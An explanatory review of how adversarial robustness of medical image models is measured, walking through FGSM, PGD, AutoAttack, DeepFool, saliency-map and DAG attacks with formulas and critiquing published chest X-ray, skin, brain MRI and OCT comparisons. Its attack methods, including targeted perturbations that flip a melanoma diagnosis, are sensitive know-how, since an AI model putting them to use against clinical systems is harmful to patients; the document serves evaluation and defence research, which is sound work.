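# Comparing the adversarial robustness of medical image models that score the same on clean data

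## Clean accuracy, adversarial examples and how robustness is scored

Medical image models are neural networks that take scans, photographs or microscope slides and return a diagnosis or an outline of some structure. Developers usually judge them on a test set of images that the network never saw in training and that experts have labeled with the right answer. The score on those unaltered images is the model's clean accuracy. Adversarial robustness is how well the model performs when somebody slightly changes the image to make it fail. Two networks with the same clean accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, and researchers have compared the robustness of medical models since 2018.

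Two models are matched when their clean scores on the same test set differ by no more than a stated margin. The robustness gap is the difference between their scores under the same attack at the same strength. These definitions don't specify which score or attack to use, and published comparisons vary a good deal in both.

### Scores for classifiers and segmentation models

A classifier gives one answer per image. It computes a raw number for each class (a logit) and converts the logits into probabilities. A skin-lesion model, for example, might return 0.83 for melanoma and 0.17 for benign. A threshold, often 0.5, turns the probability into a decision. A segmentation model does the same for every pixel, or for every voxel of a 3D scan, and the pixels it assigns to the liver form the liver's mask. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues,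 2024) treats segmentation as pixel-level classification.

Accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right. It misleads when one class is rare. If 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays show pneumonia, a model that labels every image healthy is 95% accurate. The 2023 preprint of *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* gives an example of a classifier that has high accuracy but ranks cases no better than guessing.

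The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures that ranking. The curve plots the share of diseased cases caught against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, equivalently describes AUROC as the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. A model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. Under attack the value can drop well below 0.5, because a good attack makes diseased cases score lower than healthy ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an attack that lowered every score by the same amount could ruin the decisions at a fixed threshold without changing AUROC. For the same reason, models with the same AUROC can differ in accuracy.

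For segmentation the usual measure is the Dice score,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

where $A$ is the true mask, $B$ the predicted one, and the bars count pixels. If both masks have 100 pixels and share 80 of them, Dice is 0.8. The score is harsher on small structures. A prediction that misses 10 pixels and is otherwise perfect gets 0.95 on a 100-pixel lesion and 0.995 on a 1,000-pixel organ. It is also blind to where the error lies, since ten stray pixels beside the liver cost exactly as much as ten stray pixels in the lung.

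The Hausdorff distance addresses that blind spot. It is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. One stray pixel can determine the value, so most studies report the 95% version (HD95), which replaces the maximum with the 95th percentile. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018) gives that reason in its example of a brain-tumour competition. Lower values are better, with zero the best possible and no upper limit.

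HD95 values from different papers are hard to compare because tools calculate HD95 differently. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, examined 11 open-source tools and found several non-equivalent formulas. Some tools take the 95th percentile of the distances in each direction and keep the larger value. MedPy pools the distances from both directions before taking the percentile, which is also the formula in *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026). Plastimatch averages the percentiles from the two directions. On 80 pairs of mammogram masks with 1 mm pixels, MedPy's HD95 was on average 8.6 mm lower than that of Google DeepMind's tool, and as much as 116 mm lower.

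Attacks make this worse, because a successful one can make the model predict an empty mask. Dice is then correctly 0, but the plain Hausdorff distance is undefined. Among the tools in Podobnik and Vrtovec's survey, some return infinity, "not a number" or an error, but seg-metrics returns 0, the score of a perfect segmentation. Skipping undefined values is also misleading, because it drops the attack's most complete successes from the average.

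### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. An attack uses the same machinery with the roles exchanged. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as

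$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y).$$

Here $x$ is the image, with pixel intensities between 0 and 1, $y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $L$ is the loss. The perturbation $\delta$ holds one small change per pixel. The largest absolute change is $\|\delta\|_\infty$, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps it. The ideal attack adds the $\delta$ that maximizes the loss within this budget, and $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if the model's answer is then wrong. In segmentation, $y$ is a whole mask and the loss typically sums over pixels, so a single perturbation has to cause errors across the image at once.

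For a deep network this maximum is out of reach in practice, and every practical attack approximates it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry. In a single step, it raises every pixel with a positive entry by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every pixel with a negative entry by $\varepsilon$. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to raise one network's error rate on handwritten digits to 89.4%.

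One step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

$x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step moves a pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to a distance of exactly $\varepsilon$. The projection also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. For a pixel that starts at grey level 100, with $\varepsilon$ equal to 8 levels and $\alpha$ equal to 3, three upward steps would reach 109, and the projection sets it back to 108. With a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image, PGD is the same as FGSM.

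PGD often starts at a random point inside the budget, and careful evaluators restart it several times. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. That has held up only in part. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found models on which ordinary PGD fails badly, and traced the failures to its fixed step size and the usual loss function.

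Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might succeed where the one tested failed. Many papers instead report an attack success rate, which they define in different ways. If a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 45 of those 90, robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% when calculated over the 90 images the model originally got right, and 45% when calculated over all 100.

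### What the attacker knows and wants

FGSM and PGD as described are white-box attacks, which means they require the tested model's weights to compute its gradients. A hospital's supplier has those weights, and so does anyone who downloads a public model.

In a query-based attack, the attacker only needs to be able to submit images and read the model's outputs. The attacker alters an image, keeps the change if the score for the correct class falls, and repeats this, often thousands of times. Some versions need only the predicted class, without any scores.

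In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation without access to the target. The attacker builds or downloads another model, the surrogate, attacks it with full access, and applies the resulting images to the target. According to Mądry and colleagues, such an attacker may know roughly the target's architecture and its training data. Transfer works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, but the attack is usually weaker than one computed on the target itself. The digit network that FGSM drove to 89.4% error in 2014 had a 40.9% error rate on images that Goodfellow and colleagues had computed on a second, adversarially trained network (one whose training included adversarial examples). The robustness gap between two models under transfer therefore also depends on the surrogate, and a surrogate that resembles one of them puts that model at a disadvantage.

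Attackers also differ in what they want. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims at a particular one, for instance turning "melanoma" into "benign mole", and it does so by lowering the loss for the chosen class $t$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because there is only one wrong answer. With more classes, a targeted attack is harder, but it is also useful to an evaluator who would accept any error. Croce and Hein ran one attack separately towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes and counted it as successful if any of the runs succeeded. On colour photographs, this gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons.

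### AutoAttack

Tuning an attack by hand can make a model look more robust than it is, because the attack may be tuned badly. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid this problem, using a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to choose.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of $2\varepsilon$, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. The first uses cross-entropy loss. The second uses a loss built from ratios of differences between logits, and targets nine classes in turn. The ratio matters because very large logits make a network so confident that its cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, and PGD then has no gradient to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, where misleading gradients make a model look robust. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the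 answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is query-based. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein's results show why robustness should be scored by the worst case for each image. One network had 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0% under the second. Another kept its full clean accuracy of 79.28% under FAB but dropped to 20.44% under Square Attack, the strongest of the four against it. Its robust accuracy under all four was lower still, at 18.50%, because other attacks succeeded on some images where Square Attack had failed. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

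Evaluators still use AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) tests its image classifiers with a variant of AutoAttack for randomised models, and adds PGD with five restarts, a separate Square Attack and transfer attacks from a surrogate model. Medical work needs more care with AutoAttack, because its targeted ratio loss uses the third- and fourth-largest logits, and a model that decides between pneumonia and no pneumonia has only two. Anyone who reports AutoAttack results on a two-class task must have dropped or replaced that component, and should say which they did.

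### Two linear classifiers that a clean test cannot tell apart

A small example shows how models with the same clean accuracy can differ in robustness. Suppose 101 pixels in each image carry information and mid-grey (0.5) is neutral. In a diseased image, the first pixel is 0.5 above neutral and each of the other 100 is 0.02 above. In a healthy image, they are below neutral by the same amounts. Let $u_i$ be pixel $i$'s value minus 0.5.

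Classifier A's score is the first pixel, $u_1$, and classifier B's is the sum of the other 100 pixels. Each labels an image "diseased" when its score is positive. On clean images A's score is always +0.5 or −0.5, and B's is always +2 or −2, since 100 × 0.02 = 2. Both have an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1. B looks safer because its scores are four times further from zero.

Now let an attacker change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. For any linear score with weights $w_i$, the change is

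$$\sum_i w_i \delta_i \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|,$$

and the attacker reaches this limit by moving every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. That is FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues noted is exact for linear models. Classifier A has a single weight of 1, so its score moves by at most $\varepsilon$, and it fails only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5. Classifier B has 100 weights of 1. Its score can move by $100\varepsilon$, which passes 2 as soon as $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.02.

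An 8-bit image stores grey levels from 0 to 255, so multiplying $\varepsilon$ by 255 converts it into levels. B's breaking point of 0.02 is about 5 levels, and A's is about 128.

| Budget ε | Grey levels | Largest shift of A's score (fails above 0.5) | Largest shift of B's score (fails above 2) | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 = 0.004 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.39 | 100% | 100% |
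| 4/255 = 0.016 | 4 | 0.016 | 1.57 | 100% | 100% |
| 8/255 = 0.031 | 8 | 0.031 | 3.14 | 100% | 0% |
| 128/255 = 0.502 | 128 | 0.502 | 50.2 | 0% | 0% |

The robustness gap is as large as it can be at a budget of 8 grey levels and zero at 4, so a comparison at a single budget can miss a gap.

No clean test could have found it. Every clean image contains both signals, so A and B agree on every one, and a million more images from the same source would only add a million more agreements. Random noise would not expose B either. Noise of up to 8 levels per pixel pushes some pixels up and others down, and the sum over 100 pixels typically moves by about 0.18, nowhere near the 2 that it takes to flip the answer. The attack succeeds because all 100 changes push the same way. (A later literature calls strong signals like A's robust features and faint ones like B's nonrobust.)

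The conversion into grey levels needs care with medical data. CT scanners commonly record 12 bits or more, and software maps a chosen window of intensities onto the 0 to 1 scale before passing the image to the network. If the window spans 400 Hounsfield units (the units of CT density), a budget of 8/255 is about 12.5 units, and the same $\varepsilon$ is a larger physical change in a wider window. Some studies instead rescale images to zero mean and unit variance, and an $\varepsilon$ on that scale is hard to interpret until it is converted back. Saving an image as an 8-bit file can also erase changes much smaller than 1/255, because the file stores only whole grey levels.

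Deep networks are not linear, so the example only illustrates how a gap can arise. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many separate linear pieces, which contradicts the assumption of near-linearity.

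Real networks with similar clean accuracy can differ widely in robustness. Croce and Hein's 2020 results include two defended classifiers of small colour photographs with clean accuracies of 89.69% and 89.16%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, their accuracies fell to 59.53% and 0.28%, respectively. Clean and robust accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In 2026, Habibi and colleagues increased one dimension of their network's internal units from two to four, and clean accuracy rose while robust accuracy fell sharply.

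## Skin lesions and brain MRI: the first comparison, 2018

In *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018), Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues trained three networks to classify skin lesions and three to segment brain MRI, then tested all six on clean, noisy and adversarial images. In each group, two networks had almost the same clean score but clearly different scores under attack. The researchers presented the work at the 2018 MICCAI conference on medical image computing and, as far as they knew, were the first to use adversarial examples in that field.

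### Data, networks and scores

The skin images came from Dermofit, a library of 1,300 magnified photographs in ten classes, with diagnoses confirmed by histology. Half the images were used for training and half for testing, with no patient in both halves. The brain data were 27 MRI volumes from the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS), split 80/20 by patient, which leaves about five brains for testing.

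Two of the classifiers, InceptionV3 and InceptionV4, have more than 100 layers. The third, MobileNet, is a compact network designed for mobile devices. All three started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then received the same training on skin images.

The segmentation networks were SegNet, UNet and DenseNet. They differ in their skip connections, which pass the output of one layer directly to a later one. SegNet has none, UNet has long-range ones, and DenseNet has both long- and short-range ones. The team kept the three networks similar in complexity so that any difference in robustness would reflect the skip connections.

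The 2018 scores below are accuracy for the classifiers and Dice for the segmentation networks. The attack column shows the average score over nine sets of adversarial images. The last two columns are recalculated from the scores.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Attack (average) | Drop in points | Drop as a share of clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.710 | 0.693 | 0.641 | 6.9 | 9.7% |
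| InceptionV4 | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.633 | 17.7 | 21.9% |
| MobileNet | 0.800 | 0.647 | 0.564 | 23.6 | 29.5% |
| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 | 37.2 | 44.2% |
| UNet | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 | 40.9 | 47.4% |
| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 | 19.4 | 22.5% |

InceptionV4 and MobileNet differ by at most 1 point in accuracy but by 6.9 points in robustness. UNet and DenseNet differ by at most 0.1 point in Dice but by 21.4 points in robustness.

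The paper's "% Drop" column is in percentage points, despite its name. Its entry for MobileNet is 24.55, but the model's scores, 0.800 and 0.564, differ by 23.6 points. The other five entries match the scores to within 0.2 points, and this error doesn't change any ranking.

### The attacks on the classifiers

Paschali and colleagues attacked the classifiers with FGSM, DeepFool and a saliency map attack. They didn't report the ε they used for FGSM.

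DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters a network's answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treated the network as linear near the current image. If a two-class network answers according to the sign of a score $f$, the shortest route to the boundary is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x),$$

and its length is $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. A score of 2 and a gradient of length 10 put the boundary 0.2 away. Real networks curve, so the algorithm takes this step, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the label changes. At the end it lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure that the image crosses the boundary. With more than two classes, each step heads for whichever boundary is nearest.

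In the 2015 tests, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. Its perturbations were about a fifth the size of FGSM's on average, and even smaller on ImageNet photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that imprecise attacks can lead to wrong conclusions about which networks are robust.

The saliency map attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, calculated how each output $F_j$ of the network responds to each pixel $x_i$. For a target class $t$, pixel $i$ gets the score

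$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

if brightening it raises the target's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. Otherwise it gets zero. The attack changes the best pixels, recalculates the scores and continues until the network gives the target answer or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. In practice Papernot and colleagues searched for pairs of pixels, because few single pixels met both conditions. On handwritten digits in 2015 they reached the chosen wrong answer 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average.

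These attacks don't share a limit on how much they can change an image. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same small amount, DeepFool tries to make the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, and the saliency attack can turn a pixel from black to white. An average over the three is therefore hard to interpret as robustness to attacks of any particular strength.

### Dense Adversary Generation, step by step

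For segmentation the team used Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), from Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. The attacker first picks a wrong mask. Let $T$ be the set of pixels to attack, $y_n$ the correct class of pixel $n$, $y'_n$ its class in the wrong mask, and $z_c(X, n)$ the network's logit for class $c$ at that pixel. The loss is

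$$L(X) = \sum_{n \in T} \big[\, z_{y_n}(X, n) - z_{y'_n}(X, n) \,\big].$$

Each pixel contributes the lead of its correct class over the chosen wrong one. If a pixel in the hippocampus has a logit of 5 for hippocampus and 2 for background, and the wrong mask makes it background, its contribution is 3. The contribution turns negative once background overtakes hippocampus, so the attack tries to make $L$ as low as possible. Each round has four steps:

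1. Run the network on the current image $X_m$ and keep only the pixels $T_m$ that it still labels correctly.
2. Add up, over those pixels, the direction that raises the wrong logit and lowers the correct one: $r_m = \sum_{n \in T_m} \big[\nabla z_{y'_n}(X_m, n) - \nabla z_{y_n}(X_m, n)\big]$.
3. Rescale the result to $r'_m = 0.5\, r_m / \|r_m\|_\infty$, so that the pixel that changes most moves by half a grey level (on the 0 to 255 scale).
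4. Add $r'_m$ to the image, and stop if no pixel in $T$ is still correct or after 200 rounds.

The final perturbation is the sum of the perturbations from every round. DAG has no projection step like PGD's to keep this total within a set limit, so an image that takes more rounds to fool receives a larger perturbation. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) pointed out in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* that DAG only accumulates gradients until it stops and doesn't minimize any measure of size, although the 2018 paper describes it as calculating a minimum perturbation. Paschali and colleagues' formulas also omit the rescaling and take the sum over all of $T$, so it is unclear how closely their code followed the original.

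The segmentation attacks used three kinds of target. Type A labeled every pixel as background. Type B assigned a randomly selected wrong class to a small, random share of pixels. Type C enlarged one structure and left the others unchanged.

The paper calls the resulting changes "extremely small", with a mean squared error of 0.004 for Type A and 0.002 for Types B and C. But if intensities run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's definition of an adversarial example, squaring makes the changes look smaller than they are. The typical change for Type A would then be the square root of 0.004, or about 0.063. That is 16 grey levels, twice the most that an attack with a budget of 8/255 could change any pixel. Xie and colleagues' 2017 segmentation perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 0.003, roughly twenty times smaller.

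The size may explain why the Type C perturbations evidently disrupted much more than the structure they targeted. A perfect Type C attack would damage only that structure, so the average Dice over all structures should stay high, but UNet's fell from 0.862 to between 0.636 and 0.677.

### The matched pairs, attack by attack

The team used only transfer attacks, making the adversarial images on independently trained surrogate models. The surrogate seems to have been a separate model even when it shared the target's architecture, because InceptionV3 scored 0.729 on DeepFool images made on an InceptionV3, above its clean accuracy of 0.710. DeepFool computed on the target's own weights would have left almost no correct answers.

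The full 2018 results in *Generalizability vs. Robustness* allow a fairer comparison than the averages do. Each cell below gives InceptionV4's accuracy, then MobileNet's, under the same attack from the same surrogate.

| Attack | Made on InceptionV3 | Made on InceptionV4 | Made on MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.429 / 0.335 | 0.411 / 0.275 | 0.451 / 0.213 |
| DeepFool | 0.743 / 0.726 | 0.768 / 0.731 | 0.697 / 0.672 |
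| Saliency map | 0.735 / 0.732 | 0.778 / 0.735 | 0.683 / 0.661 |

For segmentation, DenseNet's Dice comes first and UNet's second.

| Attack | Made on SegNet | Made on UNet | Made on DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.600 / 0.248 | 0.528 / 0.434 | 0.415 / 0.258 |
| Type B | 0.749 / 0.364 | 0.721 / 0.434 | 0.563 / 0.368 |
| Type C | 0.819 / 0.636 | 0.791 / 0.653 | 0.814 / 0.677 |

InceptionV4 beat MobileNet in all nine cells, and DenseNet beat UNet in all nine. Both winners led even when the surrogate shared their architecture, which normally makes an attack stronger. For example, DenseNet led UNet by 15.7 points on Type A images made on a DenseNet. These results are the paper's best evidence for its main claim, that networks with matched clean scores can respond very differently to the same attack.

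The size of the gaps is much less certain. DeepFool and the saliency attack barely worked as transfer attacks, probably because a perturbation that just crosses one network's decision boundary often fails to cross another's. InceptionV4 led MobileNet by only 2 to 3 points on average under those two attacks, and it already led by 1 point on clean images. FGSM produced about three-quarters of the average gap.

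Averaging over weak and strong attacks also distorts the comparison between the two tasks. The average scores of the two segmentation networks are 21.4 points apart, while those of the two classifiers are 6.9 points apart. If we compare each network's lowest score instead, the gap is larger for the classifiers (0.411 against 0.213, or 19.8 points) than for the segmentation networks (0.415 against 0.248, or 16.7 points).

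The gap between DenseNet and UNet also depends on the surrogate, ranging from 9.4 to 35.2 points for Type A alone. If each network instead faces Type A images made on its own architecture, UNet scores 0.434 and DenseNet 0.415, and DenseNet's lead disappears. (It keeps its lead on Types B and C.)

It is also strange that UNet did worse on Type A images made on a SegNet (0.248) than on those made on another UNet (0.434). In 2017 Xie and colleagues had found that DAG perturbations transfer well within an architecture and poorly between most architectures. In one of their tests, a perturbation cut the mean intersection over union (an overlap measure similar to Dice) of a network with the same architecture but different training data from 67.09% to 16.36%, and that of a different, deeper network only from 76.11% to 73.98%. Unusually large perturbations could explain why the brain attacks transferred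 between architectures so easily, but the 2018 paper doesn't test this.

### Whether random noise would have done as well

Testing a model with noise takes less computation than attacking it and needs no surrogate model. Paschali and colleagues argued that noise tests can't replace attacks, because noise distributions can't represent outliers and hard, ambiguous cases. To support this, they added Gaussian noise to the skin test images and Rician noise, which is typical of MRI, to the brain test images. They matched the noise to the attacks by structural similarity, a measure based on local brightness, contrast and structure that equals 1 for identical images. The noisy and adversarial images both scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

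They then plotted InceptionV3's internal representation of the skin images in two dimensions. The noisy images were close to the clean ones, while the FGSM images moved towards other classes.

Theory supports the distinction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that to change a linear classifier's answer, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. Only the component of a change perpendicular to the decision boundary moves the image toward it, and for random noise that component is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the total length. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. They also extended the result to networks whose decision boundaries curve only slightly.

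Xie and colleagues had run a cleaner control in 2017. They shuffled the rows and columns of a DAG perturbation, which rearranges its values without changing them. The original perturbation cut one network's score from 65.49 to 4.09, while the shuffled version cut it only to 65.47.

So an attack differs from noise of the same size. But in the 2018 scores, a test with noise alone would have picked the same winner in both matched pairs, which counts against the paper's argument. Gaussian noise separated InceptionV4 from MobileNet by 11.4 points, more than the attacks did on average, and Rician noise put DenseNet 8.9 points ahead of UNet. Noise also lowered MobileNet's score further (to 0.647) than DeepFool or the saliency attack did (both to about 0.71 on average). The order did change in two other pairs. UNet beat SegNet by 16.4 points under noise but trailed it by 1.7 under attack, and InceptionV4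 beat InceptionV3 by 6.8 points under noise but trailed it by 0.8 under attack.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, offered an explanation for this kind of agreement. Suppose a linear classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. The distance to its nearest error is then

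$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 1% errors, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a small photograph with 3,072 values lies 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. An error rate of 1% under heavy noise therefore implies an adversarial example very close to the clean image.

Ford and colleagues found that most test images followed this relation closely in ordinary networks trained on everyday photographs, and less closely in an adversarially trained one. They recommended testing defences on corrupted images as well as under attack. This fits Fawzi and colleagues' result. Noise as small as an attack does little harm, but the error rate under much larger noise helps predict how small a successful attack can be.

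### Which conclusions survive

Paschali and colleagues reported one score per table cell, with no repeated runs or error bars. With about five test brains, a small difference could easily be chance, and even a large one might come from a particular training run rather than the architecture. The results show a robustness gap between these trained networks, but not that DenseNets in general are more robust than UNets.

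A later one-page summary by Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples as Benchmark for Medical Imaging Neural Networks*, reported "an astounding 20% difference in robustness" between equally accurate networks. That fits the segmentation pair if "20%" means points of Dice, but the matched classifiers were 6.9 points apart.

The paper's explanation for DenseNet's result, that dense blocks and skip connections improve robustness, is weaker still. UNet has skip connections and SegNet has none, yet UNet scored lower in eight of the nine attack conditions. Long-range skip connections therefore didn't help here. Short-range ones might have, but only DenseNet had them, and it also differed from the other two networks in other ways.

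The paper also suggests, more cautiously, that depth makes classifiers more resistant. The evidence is two deep networks from one family and one compact network of a different design. InceptionV3 had the smallest drop of the three, but its accuracy was 10 points below InceptionV4's on clean data and within a point of it under attack, so the small drop is partly due to its poor clean accuracy.

The results also don't show how any of the six would fare against a white-box attack, and later work on street scenes gives little reason to expect that they would do well. In 2022, Rony and colleagues' attack made every network they tested on that data misclassify at least 99% of pixels, with an average change of less than one grey level. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, then tested segmentation networks that earlier researchers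 had trained to resist attacks. They used a varied set of stronger attacks, scored each image by its worst result, and found that those networks were not robust at all.

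## Small and large networks on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans

Developers of medical classifiers often start from a large network designed for everyday photographs, even when a much smaller one would be about as accurate. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) asked whether the smaller network is also harder to attack. In their tests on chest X-rays, a five-layer network kept 88% accuracy under an attack that left a 50-layer one with less than 1%. They advised medical practitioners who can't defend against attacks to choose the smallest model that performs adequately.

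This was surprising because Mądry and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that networks need extra capacity to resist attacks, and in 2018 Paschali and colleagues had found the compact MobileNet to be the least robust of three skin classifiers.

### Five networks, fifty models per dataset

The five-layer network was CBR-LargeT, from a family of simple networks described in *Transfusion* (2019). Its first layer has 32 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, and each later layer has twice as many as the one before. The other four networks were ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, all of which have skip connections. The team made the shorter versions by removing blocks of layers from ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs.

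The three datasets contained 5,863 chest X-rays (pneumonia or normal), about 17,800 skin images (melanoma or not) and 84,495 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Each OCT scan was labeled as normal or as one of three diseases. The team randomly split each dataset into training, validation and test images ten times, and trained every network once on each split. This gave 50 models per dataset, and standard deviations, which the 2018 comparison lacked. *Transfusion* kept each patient's images on one side of the split. The team doesn't mention doing this, so the clean accuracies may be somewhat too high.

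The attacks were white-box and targeted. FGSM and PGD both pushed each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. PGD took 20 steps of 0.1ε, and the team attacked about 150 test images per class.

On the two-class tasks, targeting the least likely class amounts to an untargeted attack, except on the few percent of images the network already misclassifies, which the attack pushes towards the correct class. On OCT, the least likely class is usually the hardest of the three wrong classes to reach, so an attack that accepted any error would probably have lowered every network's score further.

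Rodriguez and colleagues give no unit for the attack's ε. Their images run from 0 to 1, and on that scale ε = 1 would let an attacker replace any image with any other. A classifier could hardly be 88% accurate against that attack. The ε values are almost certainly in grey levels, or 255ths of the full range, the unit the team used for adversarial training.

The 2022 accuracies below are in percent, with the standard deviation over ten models.

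| Dataset | Test | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, ε = 1 | Clean | 96.4 ± 1.8 | 97.4 ± 1.0 | 97.5 ± 1.2 | 97.4 ± 1.0 | 96.9 ± 1.3 |
| | FGSM | 88.8 ± 2.1 | 24.6 ± 11.1 | 15.1 ± 10.7 | 5.8 ± 3.3 | 9.4 ± 5.8 |
| | PGD | 88.4 ± 2.3 | 15.1 ± 10.0 | 7.1 ± 9.3 | 0.4 ± 0.6 | 0.8 ± 1.2 |
| Dermoscopy, ε = 0.1 | Clean | 96.4 ± 1.0 | 95.5 ± 1.0 | 95.0 ± 1.2 | 95.1 ± 1.5 | 95.2 ± 0.9 |
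| | FGSM | 92.8 ± 1.5 | 66.3 ± 12.4 | 49.4 ± 5.7 | 53.2 ± 13.1 | 49.1 ± 7.3 |
| | PGD | 92.6 ± 1.7 | 53.3 ± 10.6 | 38.2 ± 7.7 | 41.8 ± 15.8 | 43.6 ± 14.9 |
| OCT, ε = 2 | Clean | 96.3 ± 0.7 | 95.5 ± 1.1 | 95.0 ± 0.8 | 95.1 ± 1.1 | 95.2 ± 2.7 |
| | FGSM | 88.6 ± 2.1 | 63.9 ± 6.6 | 63.0 ± 3.9 | 67.9 ± 3.9 | 68.7 ± 5.4 |
| | PGD | 78.4 ± 10.7 | 55.9 ± 8.6 | 35.2 ± 9.3 | 38.0 ± 8.2 | 36.1 ± 11.6 |

On chest X-rays, the models' clean accuracies are within 1.1 points of each other, but the robustness gap between CBR-LargeT and ResNet-50 under PGD is 87.5 points. The gap is 49 points on dermoscopy images and 42 points on OCT scans.

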